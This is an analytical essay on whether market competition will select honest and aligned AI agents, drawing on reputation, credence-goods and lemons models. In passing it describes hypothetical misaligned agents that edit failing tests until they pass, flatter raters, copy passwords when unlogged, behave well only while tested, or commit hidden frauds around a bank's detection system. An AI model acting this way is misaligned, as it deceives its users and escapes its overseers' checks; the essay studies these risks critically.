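# The argument that markets for delegated AI work will select honest agents

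## What the argument claims and who makes it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction, then reports back. Companies sell such agents to businesses that want to delegate whole jobs. Some optimists about AI argue that this market will favor honest agents. A customer who cannot trust an agent's report has to redo the work, so they expect customers to pay for agents that tell the truth and developers to compete to supply them. Some also expect this competition to produce aligned agents, meaning agents that have the aims their developers and users intend, even when nobody can check. Critics reply that customers can reward only the reliability they see, and that they see less of it as tasks get harder to check.

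Delegation means giving an agent a whole task and relying on its result without redoing the work. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to move a company's customer database to a new system. Overnight, the agent copies 300 tables, converts the dates to the new system's format, rewrites the queries that other programs use, runs tests and switches the traffic over. The next morning, the engineer reads a one-page report, believes it and moves on to other work.

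Suppose the dates in two of the tables came out wrong. A reliable agent seldom makes that kind of mistake. An honest agent may make it quite often, but it truthfully reports what it did, what it failed to do and how sure it is, so the morning page lists the two tables. An agent can easily have one quality without the other. If it gets 299 of 300 jobs right but edits a failing test on the last one until it passes, it is very reliable but not honest.

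Alignment is broader than either. An agent could write a true report every morning because true reports scored well in training, and still copy the database passwords elsewhere on a night when logging was off.

### The six premises

Laid end to end, the argument runs as follows.

1. Delegation saves money only if the buyer need not redo the work.
2. Hidden failures and false reports destroy the saving.
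3. Buyers notice the failures and false reports, and switch to another agent.
4. Developers respond by changing their agents.
5. The cheapest way to make an agent seem honest is to make it honest.
6. Honesty of this kind amounts to alignment.

Premises 1 and 2 amount to the claim that buyers want honest agents. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are needed to show that competition produces such agents, and premise 6 is needed to show that those agents are aligned. The first claim is close to obvious, and readers who accept it can easily feel that they have accepted the other two.

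Suppose the engineer would need 40 hours at $100 an hour to move the database, which comes to $4,000, and the agent costs $200. The company saves $3,800 if it trusts the agent's report. If the engineer checks everything afterwards and that takes 30 hours, the checking cost (what a buyer must spend to find out whether delegated work is sound) is $3,000, and the saving drops to $800. If the company skips the check and there is a 5% risk that the agent has silently corrupted something that will cost $50,000 to fix, the expected loss is $2,500 and the expected saving is $1,300. At a 7.6% risk, the expected saving is zero. This assumes that the engineer would have made no mistakes, which favors the engineer in the comparison.

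If the failure rate stays at 5% but the agent reports every failure in the morning, while an engineer can still fix it for $1,000, the expected cost of failure falls from $2,500 to $50. The saving comes from honesty, since the agent is no better at moving databases. This part of the argument is hard to fault, though the agent must know that a job went wrong, which is a matter of ability as much as honesty.

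The trouble starts with the premise that buyers notice. Write *q* for the chance that a job contains a hidden failure, *d* for the detection probability, meaning the chance that the buyer notices the failure and traces it to the agent, and *R* for the revenue that the developer loses when that happens. Hidden failures then cost the developer about

$$q \times d \times R$$

per job. A developer can shrink that number by lowering *q*, either with better work or with truthful reports, since a failure on the morning page is no longer hidden. But lowering *d* shrinks it just as well. An agent that writes smooth, confident reports and leaves few traces of what it did will lose its developer fewer customers than a clumsy liar would.

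Premise 5 depends on how much effort it takes to fake good work compared with doing it. The premise seems plausible for the database, because a false report has to stay consistent with the logs, the data and next month's invoices, and somebody will eventually complain about the dates. But the buyer of a market forecast or a long legal memorandum may never learn whether the work was good. Economists call such products credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. An agent can easily sound confident in this kind of work, and the buyer may never come across a fact that contradicts it.

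### Two kinds of selection

"Selection" in this argument refers to two processes. In market selection, buyers choose among agents, so some products grow and others disappear. In training selection, developers reinforce the behaviour that tests, raters or customers reward.

Market selection changes which models people use, but it is slow and coarse. The company with the database may not decide whether to renew its contract until a year later, and the decision depends partly on price. If the company cancels, the developer learns almost nothing about which sentence in which report was false. Training selection works on single attempts at single tasks. The model tries a task many times, a test or a person scores each attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

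Premise 4, that developers respond, links the two processes, and a lot can go wrong there. A developer whose customers want honest reports can't measure honesty directly, so it has to train on something else, such as whether the tests passed or whether a rater liked the report. An agent that can edit the tests may learn to edit them. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. Raters who like good news will teach sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them rather than what is accurate. Even if every buyer wants honesty and every developer sincerely tries to supply it, training could still produce agents that are mainly good at looking honest.

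The startup Mechanize sells material for this training. Its pitch, which appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, observed that AI models were unreliable and failed to stay on course in long plans, which prevented companies from gaining most of the value of automating work. It compared that value to the roughly $18 trillion a year that US workers earn. Mechanize proposed building simulated workplaces in which agents learn by trial and reward. The pitch more or less turns premises 1 and 4 into a business plan. Whether this training produces an honest agent depends on what the simulation scores, and a simulation that scores only finished work gives no credit for honestly reporting unfinished work.

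### Who holds which part

Few people defend all six premises. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the market prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI systems, and market forces to drive most of that change, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They think regulation should reinforce the effect.

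Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about control, not about honest models. They use "control" to mean measures such as audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs, minimal access rights and reversible actions. In the database example, the agent would work on a copy, have access only to the tables it needs and halt if the row counts stopped matching. A company could buy all of that without asking whether the model would lie. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of model alignment as a main line of defence and want most of the protection to sit outside the model. They accept that bad AI work costs money and that firms will react, but their prediction doesn't depend on premise 5 or 6.

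Parts of the essay are hard to reconcile with the optimistic reading. The two write that when a person must approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the arrangement either decays into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe rival. Competition therefore discourages checking wherever checking is expensive. They expect cheaper kinds of oversight to fill the gap. They also expect firms to be constantly tempted to let AI do larger tasks end to end, which makes the work harder to follow, and they count on the added risk to hold firms back. That restraint depends on the firm seeing the risk and bearing its cost. They acknowledge that this often fails: consumers struggle to judge product safety, and industries from steamboats to meatpacking raced to the bottom when companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others. They contrast self-driving cars, where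 people can trace a harm to the product, with social media, where they mostly can't.

One of its examples shows that apparent reliability, meaning how dependable a product looks to the buyer, can differ greatly from actual reliability even when nobody lies. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from cases that doctors had already identified.

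Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to premise 6 when they discuss catastrophic misalignment, which they regard as a speculative risk. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so a system that takes commands too literally will fail early. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them as fast as possible, people would switch it off and redesign it. This selection argument is fair against clumsy misalignment, but it has much less force against a system that behaves well for as long as people are testing it. They treat that case, known as deceptive alignment, as an engineering problem. They say that developers can examine the system's internals, other AI can help to detect deception, and there are further defences downstream. These are reasons to think that developers and auditors might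 catch a deceptive system, but not that customers would.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that consumer preferences and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than the convictions of their developers will. He was responding to the view that the first team to build artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of what people can do, will settle its values more or less alone. Barnett doubts that there will be a clear "first" system. He argues that companies that ignore their customers generally lose to companies that don't, and that laws constrain all of them. He saw both forces already shaping products such as OpenAI's GPT-4. He allows that high training costs favour a few very large firms, that a government might take over AI development, and that developers may grow rich enough to get their way regardless. Still, he thinks people should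 worry less about the character of the heads of AI companies and more about market structure and institutions.

Barnett's argument applies only if somebody has solved the technical problem of alignment. He argues that if developers can give an AI system whatever aims they choose, customers will have a large say in the choice. He doesn't claim here that customer demand will give developers this ability. Catering to customers also doesn't always mean being honest, since some customers like flattery.

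Some of the people best placed to know whether safety sells also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its public identity on safety. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) reported that this was helping the company, then worth $183 billion, win over big business. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2026) that the company was under an incredible amount of commercial pressure, and that it made this harder on itself with "all this safety stuff". Safety can be both a selling point and a handicap if customers pay for the part they notice in daily use and ignore precautions against rare disasters or harm to outsiders. That explanation is a guess, though it fits what the critics would expect.

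Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue 2026), critics held that the listing would test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. A week later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) described a trillion-dollar public company that was losing allies who had helped to make it. The full six-premise argument requires profit and safety to coincide so closely that a stock-market listing would be no cause for concern. These critics evidently think the two diverge in some cases.

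### An exchange about obedience

Two writers in an online discussion identified the argument's weak point faster than most longer treatments do. The optimist had predicted that AI agents would be very obedient. They would work towards a result during any longer task, but would have no lasting goals of their own. The critic objected that this prediction relied too heavily on the agents of the day, which needed constant supervision. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the critic said, owed their valuations to the hope of agents that would need hardly any supervision, and those agents might seem safe without anyone being able to tell whether they were.

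The optimist predicted that developers under market pressure will either solve the problem of disobedience or try hard and visibly fail, because disobedience badly hurts an agent's commercial value. The optimist denied extrapolating this from current agents. The position is cleverer than simple faith in markets because it allows for failure. On this view, if developers can't make agents obedient, few customers will buy them, so disobedient agents won't spread and the world won't be much worse off.

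The critic answered that disobedience lowers an agent's market value only when somebody can detect it and it costs the user money fairly soon. Otherwise the market doesn't penalise it, and users may even reward it. For example, an agent might work out how a bank's fraud-detection system operates and then, without being asked, commit small frauds on its user's behalf. The user would be delighted to see payments go through smoothly, while the agent would have learned where the financial system's blind spots are. The optimist had predicted either a solution or a visible failure, but the critic described a third outcome, in which the agents sell well and the failure stays hidden.

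The fraud example involves two separate problems. The user can't see what the agent is doing, and someone else bears the loss. Better monitoring would deal with the hidden conduct, but it would do little about a user who finds out and doesn't mind. The bank needs a court or a regulator to deal with that user.

An optimist can reply that even a low probability of detection, *d*, may be enough, because a developer sells the same model to many customers. If 5% of 100,000 jobs contain a hidden failure and *d* is 1%, buyers will detect about 50 failures, and newspaper coverage of a few could hurt sales everywhere. This reply works for failures that are hard to spot, but if no buyer can spot them, *d* is zero and the number of jobs makes no difference.

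The critic also argued that models of that time stayed fixed between expensive training runs, so testers could examine them at leisure, whereas future agents would keep learning after release. The critic expected such agents to become subtly disobedient, always with an explanation ready, until they had enough power to stop pretending. This prediction assumes that agents will have lasting aims of their own, which the optimist denied at the outset, and market incentives alone can't settle whether they will. The point about detection doesn't need that assumption, since an agent with no aims can still hand over bad work that nobody notices.

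The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Economic models of reputation and competition bear on premises 3 and 5 by showing when honesty is profitable for a seller and when concealment is more profitable. Market experiments with human and AI sellers test whether buyers switch and whether sellers change their conduct when buyers do. The evidence on premise 5 in its training form comes from experiments that reward models for approval and then examine what the models learned. Trials and surveys of people judging AI work give rough estimates of the checking cost in premise 1 and the detection probability behind premise 3. The commercial record bears on premises 2 to 4 outside the laboratory, since it shows what buyers have paid for and what developers have changed in response. Premise 6 needs evidence about an agent's aims, which sales figures don't provide.

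## Economic models in which competition rewards honesty

How much a buyer will pay for an honest agent depends on what the buyer would do without one. Suppose a task is worth $3,000 to a company if done properly. An employee can do it for $1,000, which leaves the company $2,000 better off. An agent will attempt it for $50, but if the agent fails and nobody notices, the company loses the $50 and a further $5,000.

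Write *s* for the agent's success rate. A company that delegates the task and never checks the result gains, on average,

$$3000s - 5000(1-s) - 50$$

dollars, which beats the employee's $2,000 only if *s* is above 88%. Now suppose that a $300 check catches every failure, so that the employee can step in and do the failed tasks for $1,000 each. The average gain becomes

$$3000 - 50 - 300 - 1000(1-s),$$

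and an agent that succeeds just over 35% of the time is worth hiring. If the agent itself reports every failure truthfully, the company can skip the check, and 5% is enough.

| What the company does | Success rate above which delegation pays | Average gain per task at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the task to the employee | n/a | $2,000 |
| Delegates without checking | 88% | $2,150 |
| Delegates and pays for the $300 check | 35% | $2,550 |
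| Delegates to an agent that reports every failure | 5% | $2,850 |

At a 90% success rate, honesty is worth $300 a task to a company that can check the work, because it saves the price of the check, and $700 a task to a company that can't. Demand for honesty therefore rises as checking gets harder. This is the optimists' strongest point, since critics usually say the market argument fails for hard-to-check work.

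The $700 comes entirely from failures. Each failure the agent admits saves the company $7,000, because it avoids a $5,000 loss and rescues a $3,000 task for $1,000. At 90% success, that happens once in ten tasks. At 99% success, honesty is worth only $70 a task, so buyers have less reason to pay for it as agents get more reliable, unless they also start delegating work with more at stake. A more basic problem is that the company without a check, which would pay the most for an honest agent, is also the least able to tell which agents are honest.

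### What a cheat stands to lose

Economists' usual answer to that problem is repeat business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the prospect of future sales is enough to keep a seller honest. Their model excludes everything else that might keep a seller honest. No court enforces contracts, and managers care only about money. Buyers can't judge quality above some minimum until after they have bought, but they talk to each other. If a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and none trusts its promises again.

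In a perfectly competitive market, the threat of losing future sales does not keep firms honest. The price falls to the cost of honest production, so an honest firm makes no profit on its future sales and loses nothing when they disappear. It would earn more by charging the price of a good product once and delivering a bad one. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for more than minimum quality, so nobody makes the good product, although people would happily have paid for it.

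The remedy is a price above cost. Suppose an honest firm earns a premium *P* in each period, and a cheat can save an extra *S* in one period before customers find out. If *r* is the interest rate per period and the firm sells the same amount either way, Klein and Leffler's condition for honesty simplifies to

$$\frac{P}{r} \ge \frac{P+S}{1+r}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad P \ge rS.$$

Suppose a developer could save $30 a task by skimping on verification. If customers buy once a year and the interest rate is 5%, a premium of $1.50 a task keeps the developer honest. If customers buy every week, three cents is enough. Companies give agents work every day, so by this reckoning a tiny premium should keep developers honest, provided customers find out about any skimping by their next purchase.

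The idea of paying a premium for trustworthiness goes back at least to Adam Smith, who attributed the high wages of goldsmiths to the precious metal that customers entrusted to them. This premium conflicts with the hope, common among people who expect competition to produce honest agents, that competition will also make agents cheap. In this model, sensible buyers treat a price close to cost as a warning sign and avoid it. If most buyers chose the cheapest agent that claimed to be honest, they would destroy the premium that gives developers a reason to be honest.

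High prices attract new firms, which can't charge less without making customers suspicious, so they compete in other ways. Klein and Leffler argue that firms spend the premium on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising and expensive shop signs. This spending works like a deposit that a firm forfeits if it cheats. Specialised equipment can serve the same purpose. By that logic, the big AI developers have put down a very large deposit, since they have spent heavily on training models and building their brands, and could recover only part of that money if customers left.

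The simplified formula leaves out a cheat's temptation to sell as much as possible before buyers find out. Klein and Leffler find that some premium will usually still deter cheating, as long as the cheat can't expand output too much. At 5% interest, the limit is roughly an extra twenty times normal output. They give money as an example of a product that exceeds the limit, because it costs almost nothing to print. Software is closer to money than to most goods because extra copies cost so little, but an agent needs computing capacity for every task, which slows how quickly a dishonest developer can expand sales.

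These models also assume that a disgraced firm can't return under a new name. That is reasonable for a famous developer, but less so for a small firm that sells agents built on somebody else's model, or for agents that trade under identities anyone can create for almost nothing. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines when reputation can still work in this last case, where whoever controls the agent can drop one identity and start another. Reputation also fails if everybody knows the date of a firm's last sale, because the firm will cheat on that sale. Buyers expect this, so the firm can't earn their trust by being honest on the sale before it and will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Developers regularly retire model versions, so reputation has to attach to the company and not to the version.

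The managers in this model are honest only while lying costs them more than it saves. That is enough to support the claim that competition produces honest behaviour, but it doesn't support the claim that the seller or the agent has come to care about honesty.

### Paying for checks that users can't see

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, apply the same reasoning to AI. In their model, competing sellers buy answers from the developers of large models, check them, and resell them to users. A hallucination is a wrong answer or a false claim to have done something. Users can see the price and which large model the seller uses, but not how much checking the seller does.

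If a seller puts effort *e* into checking, the chance of a hallucination is

$$h(e) = h_0 \exp(-\beta e),$$

where *h*₀ is the model's error rate with no checking and *β* measures how well checking works. Each extra unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, while the cost of effort, *c*(*e*), climbs faster and faster.

The user then sees whether the answer was a hallucination. If it was, the user leaves for good. If not, the relationship goes on for another period. A seller who skips the checks saves *c*(*e*) today but raises the chance of losing the customer from *h*(*e*) to *h*₀. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

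$$c(e) \le \delta\,[h_0 - h(e)]\,V, \qquad V = \frac{p - k - c(e)}{1-\delta(1-h(e))}.$$

Here *V* is what the customer is worth to the seller, *p* is the price and *k* is the fee for the underlying model. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the seller cares about the next period compared with this one.

Competition pushes the price down until the seller is only just willing to check. That gives an enforcement price, the lowest price at which users can expect effort *e*:

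$$p = k + c(e)\,[1+R(e)], \qquad R(e) = \frac{1-\delta(1-h(e))}{\delta\,(h_0-h(e))}.$$

The markup, *c*(*e*)*R*(*e*), corresponds to Klein and Leffler's premium. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, the underlying model hallucinates 20% of the time, *δ* is 0.95, and a correct answer is worth 1 to a user with little at stake. One unit of effort halves the error rate to about 10%. The price is then about 0.36, made up of 0.05 for the model, 0.125 for the checking and 0.19 in markup. More than half of what the user pays is therefore markup, which gives the seller something to lose. With a less patient seller, at a *δ* of 0.75, the price for the same amount of checking would have to be about 0.71.

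If *δ* is zero, the right-hand side of the incentive condition is zero and sellers do no checking, however many competitors they have. They compete only on what users can see, which is the choice of model and its price. Under these assumptions, careful work requires both competition and sellers who care about the future.

The main theorem concerns the mix of users. In the example, a high-stakes user gains 3 from a correct answer and loses 10 from a hallucination, while a low-stakes user gains 1 and loses 1.5. All users get the same contract, and competition leads sellers to offer the one that is best for the average user. Effort and price rise with the share of high-stakes users. Once these users make up about a quarter of the market, sellers also switch to a more expensive underlying model with fewer errors. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that fields such as law and medicine will get more thoroughly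 checked AI services. By the same logic, a lawyer who uses a service aimed mostly at hobbyists gets only the level of checking that suits hobbyists.

All of this depends on users noticing every hallucination, because an unnoticed error doesn't hurt the seller. The assumption looks weakest in the fields where the model predicts the best work, such as law, because legal advice is often a credence good, meaning that clients can't easily judge its quality even after receiving it.

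In the model, a seller also can't return an answer with a note saying that the answer failed the checks. Such a note was worth $7,000 to the company in the earlier example, but whether the market rewards it depends on customers. If they drop an agent as readily for admitting a failure as for hiding one, the developer has no commercial reason to make the agent admit failures.

### Rival advisers with their own interests

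So far the sellers have wanted only money. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who also want to influence what the user does. In its example, a doctor consults several AI systems, each backed by a different drug company. Every company prefers good treatment, other things being equal, but also gains when the doctor prescribes its own drug, so none of the systems is aligned with the doctor. But exactly one company gets the extra gain whichever drug the doctor chooses, so these gains don't bias the average of the companies' interests towards any drug, and that average matches the doctor's interests.

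The general condition is called approximate market alignment. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's benefit from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) be the benefit to developer *i*, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition holds with error *ε* if there are weights *wᵢ*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the facts

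$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

In the version of the model that most resembles a market, each developer fixes how its system will behave in conversation. The user evaluates all the systems and picks the one that would serve her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing only its own system, the user does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

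The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user did worse than that in equilibrium. Any developer could then win her over by switching to the perfectly aligned system, and she would gain more than 2*ε*. The weighted average of the developers' interests follows hers to within *ε*, so it would rise too. At least one developer would therefore gain by switching, which is impossible in equilibrium. In the doctor's case, that developer might be a company whose drug is the right treatment for many patients but loses out under the current biased advice.

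The good result comes from advisers knowing that a rival could offer something better, not from opposed biases alone. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, whose interests add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the judge scores 5/3 on average, the same as by ignoring both and convicting everybody. Always reaching the right verdict would score 2.

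The paper tested whether the condition is realistic by having an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate 1,000 moral scenarios in the role of an ordinary person and treating those ratings as the user's interests. A hundred rewordings of the instruction produced a hundred slightly different advisers. The best weighted mix of advisers had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser, and about 71% less when real viewers' average film ratings were used as the user's interests. In a simulated market with up to six advisers, the user never did worse than the theorem's bound, and in most cases adding a second adviser helped a lot.

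This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The tests used a hundred rewordings of an instruction to one model rather than a hundred rival companies. They also measured average error, whereas the theorem needs the error to be small for every action in every situation. The theorem assumes that the user can work out exactly how well each system would serve her, so it takes for granted the optimist's claim that buyers notice. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised.

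A bias that all the advisers share does more damage. Suppose every drug company earns more when the doctor prescribes something than when she prescribes nothing. Every adviser then leans towards prescribing, and so does every weighted mix of them. No company gains by giving different advice, because they all like the result. If each developer's interests equal the user's plus the same bias, it follows from the definition that the guarantee weakens by the full size of the bias. A bias that swings the score by 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale lowers the guarantee by 0.3, however many advisers the user has.

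Collina and colleagues show that enough advisers will satisfy the condition if each developer aims for the user's interests and the developers' errors are independent and not systematic. With ten possible actions, ten possible states of the facts and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives 415 as the number of developers needed for 95% confidence that the condition holds. Fewer may be enough, but only a handful of companies make leading models. Those companies also train on much of the same text and reward similar things, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In the film test, a plain average of the hundred advisers did worse than the best single one, which hints that their errors were not cancelling out.

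Different users also want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, show that under a similar condition competition can still serve each user well if developers can tailor their systems to each one. If one system has to serve everybody, competition can fail completely. Their counterexample has two developers and two users. One developer gains a little when Ann learns the truth and more when Bob stays ignorant, while the other has the same preferences with Ann and Bob swapped. Each system has to tell both users the same thing, so both developers reveal nothing useful, and neither would gain by doing otherwise. Tailoring solves this problem but weakens reputation of the Klein and Leffler kind, because Bob learns less about his own version from a complaint about Ann's.

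### How much misalignment a buyer can live with

Market prices can also restrain a misaligned agent when nobody is choosing between agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies that give computing capacity to an agent, which splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. The agent's objective includes both the company's profit and the agent's score on the unauthorised task. When agents everywhere divert more capacity, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable, so each agent has a reason to divert less.

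The restraint has limits. In the model, diversion raises the risk of a disaster that hits the whole economy. The disaster would cut profits but not the agent's test score, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to the agent. With one set of numbers, Pinter finds three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The restraint also works only because the agent's objective includes profit. But if the agent puts little enough weight on the score, it diverts nothing, and a customer who sees only its conduct has no complaint even though its aims are misaligned.

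Such a customer may be right to keep using the agent. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' competence makes up for the conflict of interest. In their analysis, how closely an agent's values must match the buyer's before delegation makes sense depends heavily on how much the buyer delegates.

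They begin with a buyer who would hand the agent any decision whatever. Let *u* be the buyer's values and *π* the buyer's beliefs, let *V* and *P* be the agent's, and let *T* stand for the full facts about what the agent believes and values. Under some technical assumptions, Herrmann and colleagues prove that such universal delegation is rational only if, for every pair of options *a* and *b*,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(a)\mid T] > \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(b)\mid T] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_P[V(a)] > \mathbb{E}_P[V(b)].$$

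The condition requires that if the buyer learned exactly what the agent believes and values, and then preferred *a* to *b*, the agent would also prefer *a* to *b*. This amounts to near-perfect alignment. The condition is so strict because it covers every possible decision. If the buyer and agent disagree about a single pair of options, the buyer shouldn't have handed over a choice between just those options.

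Limited delegation requires much less, because the agent's judgement can be imperfect as long as it is good enough for the kind of decision being delegated. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a buyer who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price not yet known. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, and the buyer believes these estimates are far too timid: it always rains when the agent says 60% and never when it says 40%. The buyer therefore expects delegating the bet to be at least as good as deciding alone, whatever the price. The two would still disagree about some bets. At a price of 90 cents, the agent would turn down the bet even when it puts rain at 60%, while the buyer, on hearing that figure, would want to take it.

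An agent may also have options that the buyer lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call the agent's reach. If those options are good enough, the buyer can do better with a misaligned agent than with a well-aligned one that has less reach. Greater reach can also leave the buyer worse off, since some of the added options may be terrible.

Most buyers of agents are in the position of the person with the rain bet. A company that wants its database moved needs an agent that makes acceptable choices about tables and dates, and it has little reason to pay for agreement about anything else. Optimists can reply, with some justification, that companies will demand something closer to full alignment as they delegate more kinds of work. But even a company that delegated everything would judge the agent by its average result on the particular mix of decisions that company faced. A decision that comes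 up once in ten million tasks hardly affects that average, unless the damage is enormous and the company pays for it.

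## Economic models in which the reward for honesty fails

In the model of Iyidogan and Ozkes, users notice every hallucination and leave after the first one. Real users miss some hallucinations. Iyidogan and Ozkes don't work out that case, but their equations extend to it easily. The calculation that follows is such an extension, not a result from their paper.

### When users miss some of the errors

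Let *d* be the detection probability, here the chance that a user notices a given hallucination and leaves because of it. A seller who puts effort *e* into checking now loses the customer with probability *d* × *h*(*e*) in each period, and skipping the checks raises that probability by only *d* × [*h*₀ − *h*(*e*)]. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

$$c(e) \le \delta\,d\,[h_0 - h(e)]\,V, \qquad V = \frac{p - k - c(e)}{1-\delta(1-d\,h(e))}.$$

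The other symbols mean what they meant before: *V* is the value of the customer to the seller, for example, and *δ* is the weight on the next period. Competition again pushes the price down until the two sides of the condition are equal. The markup at that point, *m* = *p* − *k* − *c*(*e*), is

$$m = \frac{c(e)\,h(e)}{h_0-h(e)} + \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{(1-\delta)\,c(e)}{\delta\,[h_0-h(e)]}.$$

In Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, with *δ* at 0.95, *m* is roughly 0.123 + 0.065/*d* for one unit of effort. Only the last term depends on *d*, and it doubles when *d* halves.

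The table shows how much the low-stakes and high-stakes users in the example gain from an average answer after paying for it, assuming an error does the same damage whether or not the user notices it.

| Service | Markup | Price | Low-stakes user's gain | High-stakes user's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked answers | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Checked, users notice every error | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 1.35 |
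| Checked, users notice 10% of errors | 0.78 | 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.76 |
| Checked, users notice 1% of errors | 6.66 | 6.83 | −6.08 | −5.12 |

The checking costs 0.125 in every case. The rest of the increase is money the seller must stand to lose. If a cheat seldom loses a customer, each customer must be worth a lot for the threat of losing one to have any effect. At 1% detection, the necessary markup is more than twice the 3 that a correct answer is worth to a high-stakes user. Nobody will pay that, so everybody buys unchecked answers, including users for whom an error costs 10.

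Letting sellers offer lighter checking at a lower price doesn't help much. At 1% detection, even a small amount of checking adds more than twice as much to the price as it saves a high-stakes user. Below about 3%, no amount of checking is worth its price to anyone in the example.

Frequent purchases greatly reduce the markup. A *δ* of 0.95 roughly fits a customer who buys once a year when the interest rate is 5%. If the customer buys on 250 days a year, *δ* is about 0.9998, and the markup at 1% detection drops from 6.66 to 0.15. A seller who cheats every day will get caught fairly soon, even if the risk on any one day is small, so a low detection probability need not ruin the market for routine daily work. But this assumes the customer gets a new chance to notice the cheating with each purchase, and someone who can't recognize a false legal citation one day probably can't recognize one the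 next day.

### Lemons among AI agents

Users in this model at least know how much checking a seller has reason to do at a given price. George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars dealt with buyers who can't tell sellers apart at all. Suppose three developers sell agents for the same job. The agents' work is worth $100, $200 and $300 to a buyer and costs the developers $80, $160 and $240, so each sale would benefit both sides. A buyer who can't tell the agents apart will pay at most the average value, $200, so the best developer withdraws. The average value of the remaining two is $150, so the middle developer withdraws as well, leaving only the worst agent on the market. Economists call this kind of collapse a market for lemons, after the American term for a bad car.

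*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the idea to agents that hire other agents. Public registries let an agent find another one and hand it part of a job. A listing in the usual formats states which skills an agent has and how to call on them, but has no field for how often its work is right. In Mittal's example, an agent reviewing a contract hires another to summarize the clauses about who compensates whom. The hired agent runs on a cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but mixes up the parties, and nothing in the exchange reveals the error. The hired agent may not be deceiving anyone on purpose, since language models are often wrong about their own competence, but the buyer is no better off.

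If one kind of listing attracted more business than another, unreliable agents would copy it, because copying costs nothing. Buyers therefore learn nothing from such listings and treat all agents as average. A developer who spends money on reliability then gets no more work and no higher fees than one who doesn't, so no developer spends it.

Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which reliable agents succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Half of the developers invest in reliability at the start, but within a few rounds almost none do, and buyers' success rate falls to 55%. Errors compound when agents pass work along a chain, so a chain of five unreliable agents gets the right result only about 5% of the time. Mittal chose these numbers, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't measure how bad real registries are.

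The remedy is a test that costs more to fake than a developer gains by faking it. A buyer might include a task whose answer it already knows, or an independent tester might publish results that anyone can reproduce. In the simulation, the market recovers as soon as the cost of faking exceeds the gain. When the cost is one and a half times the gain, about 58% of developers invest in reliability, and buyers get a success rate close to 92%.

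The collapse in Mittal's model applies better to unknown agents in an open registry than to a large developer selling under its own name, because a company can try out a well-known product for months before signing a contract. Mittal also accepts that the problem may be impossible to fix in some parts of the market. A test task needs a known answer, and many of the jobs that companies most want to delegate, such as forecasting demand for a new product, don't have one.

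### When credence goods markets work

Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence good" in a 1973 article on how much fraud persists under free competition. Their standard example was repairs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) reports that Darby and Karni found the type of fraud depends on how busy the experts are. Experts with time to spare are tempted to do unnecessary work, while those with too many customers are tempted to charge for work they haven't done.

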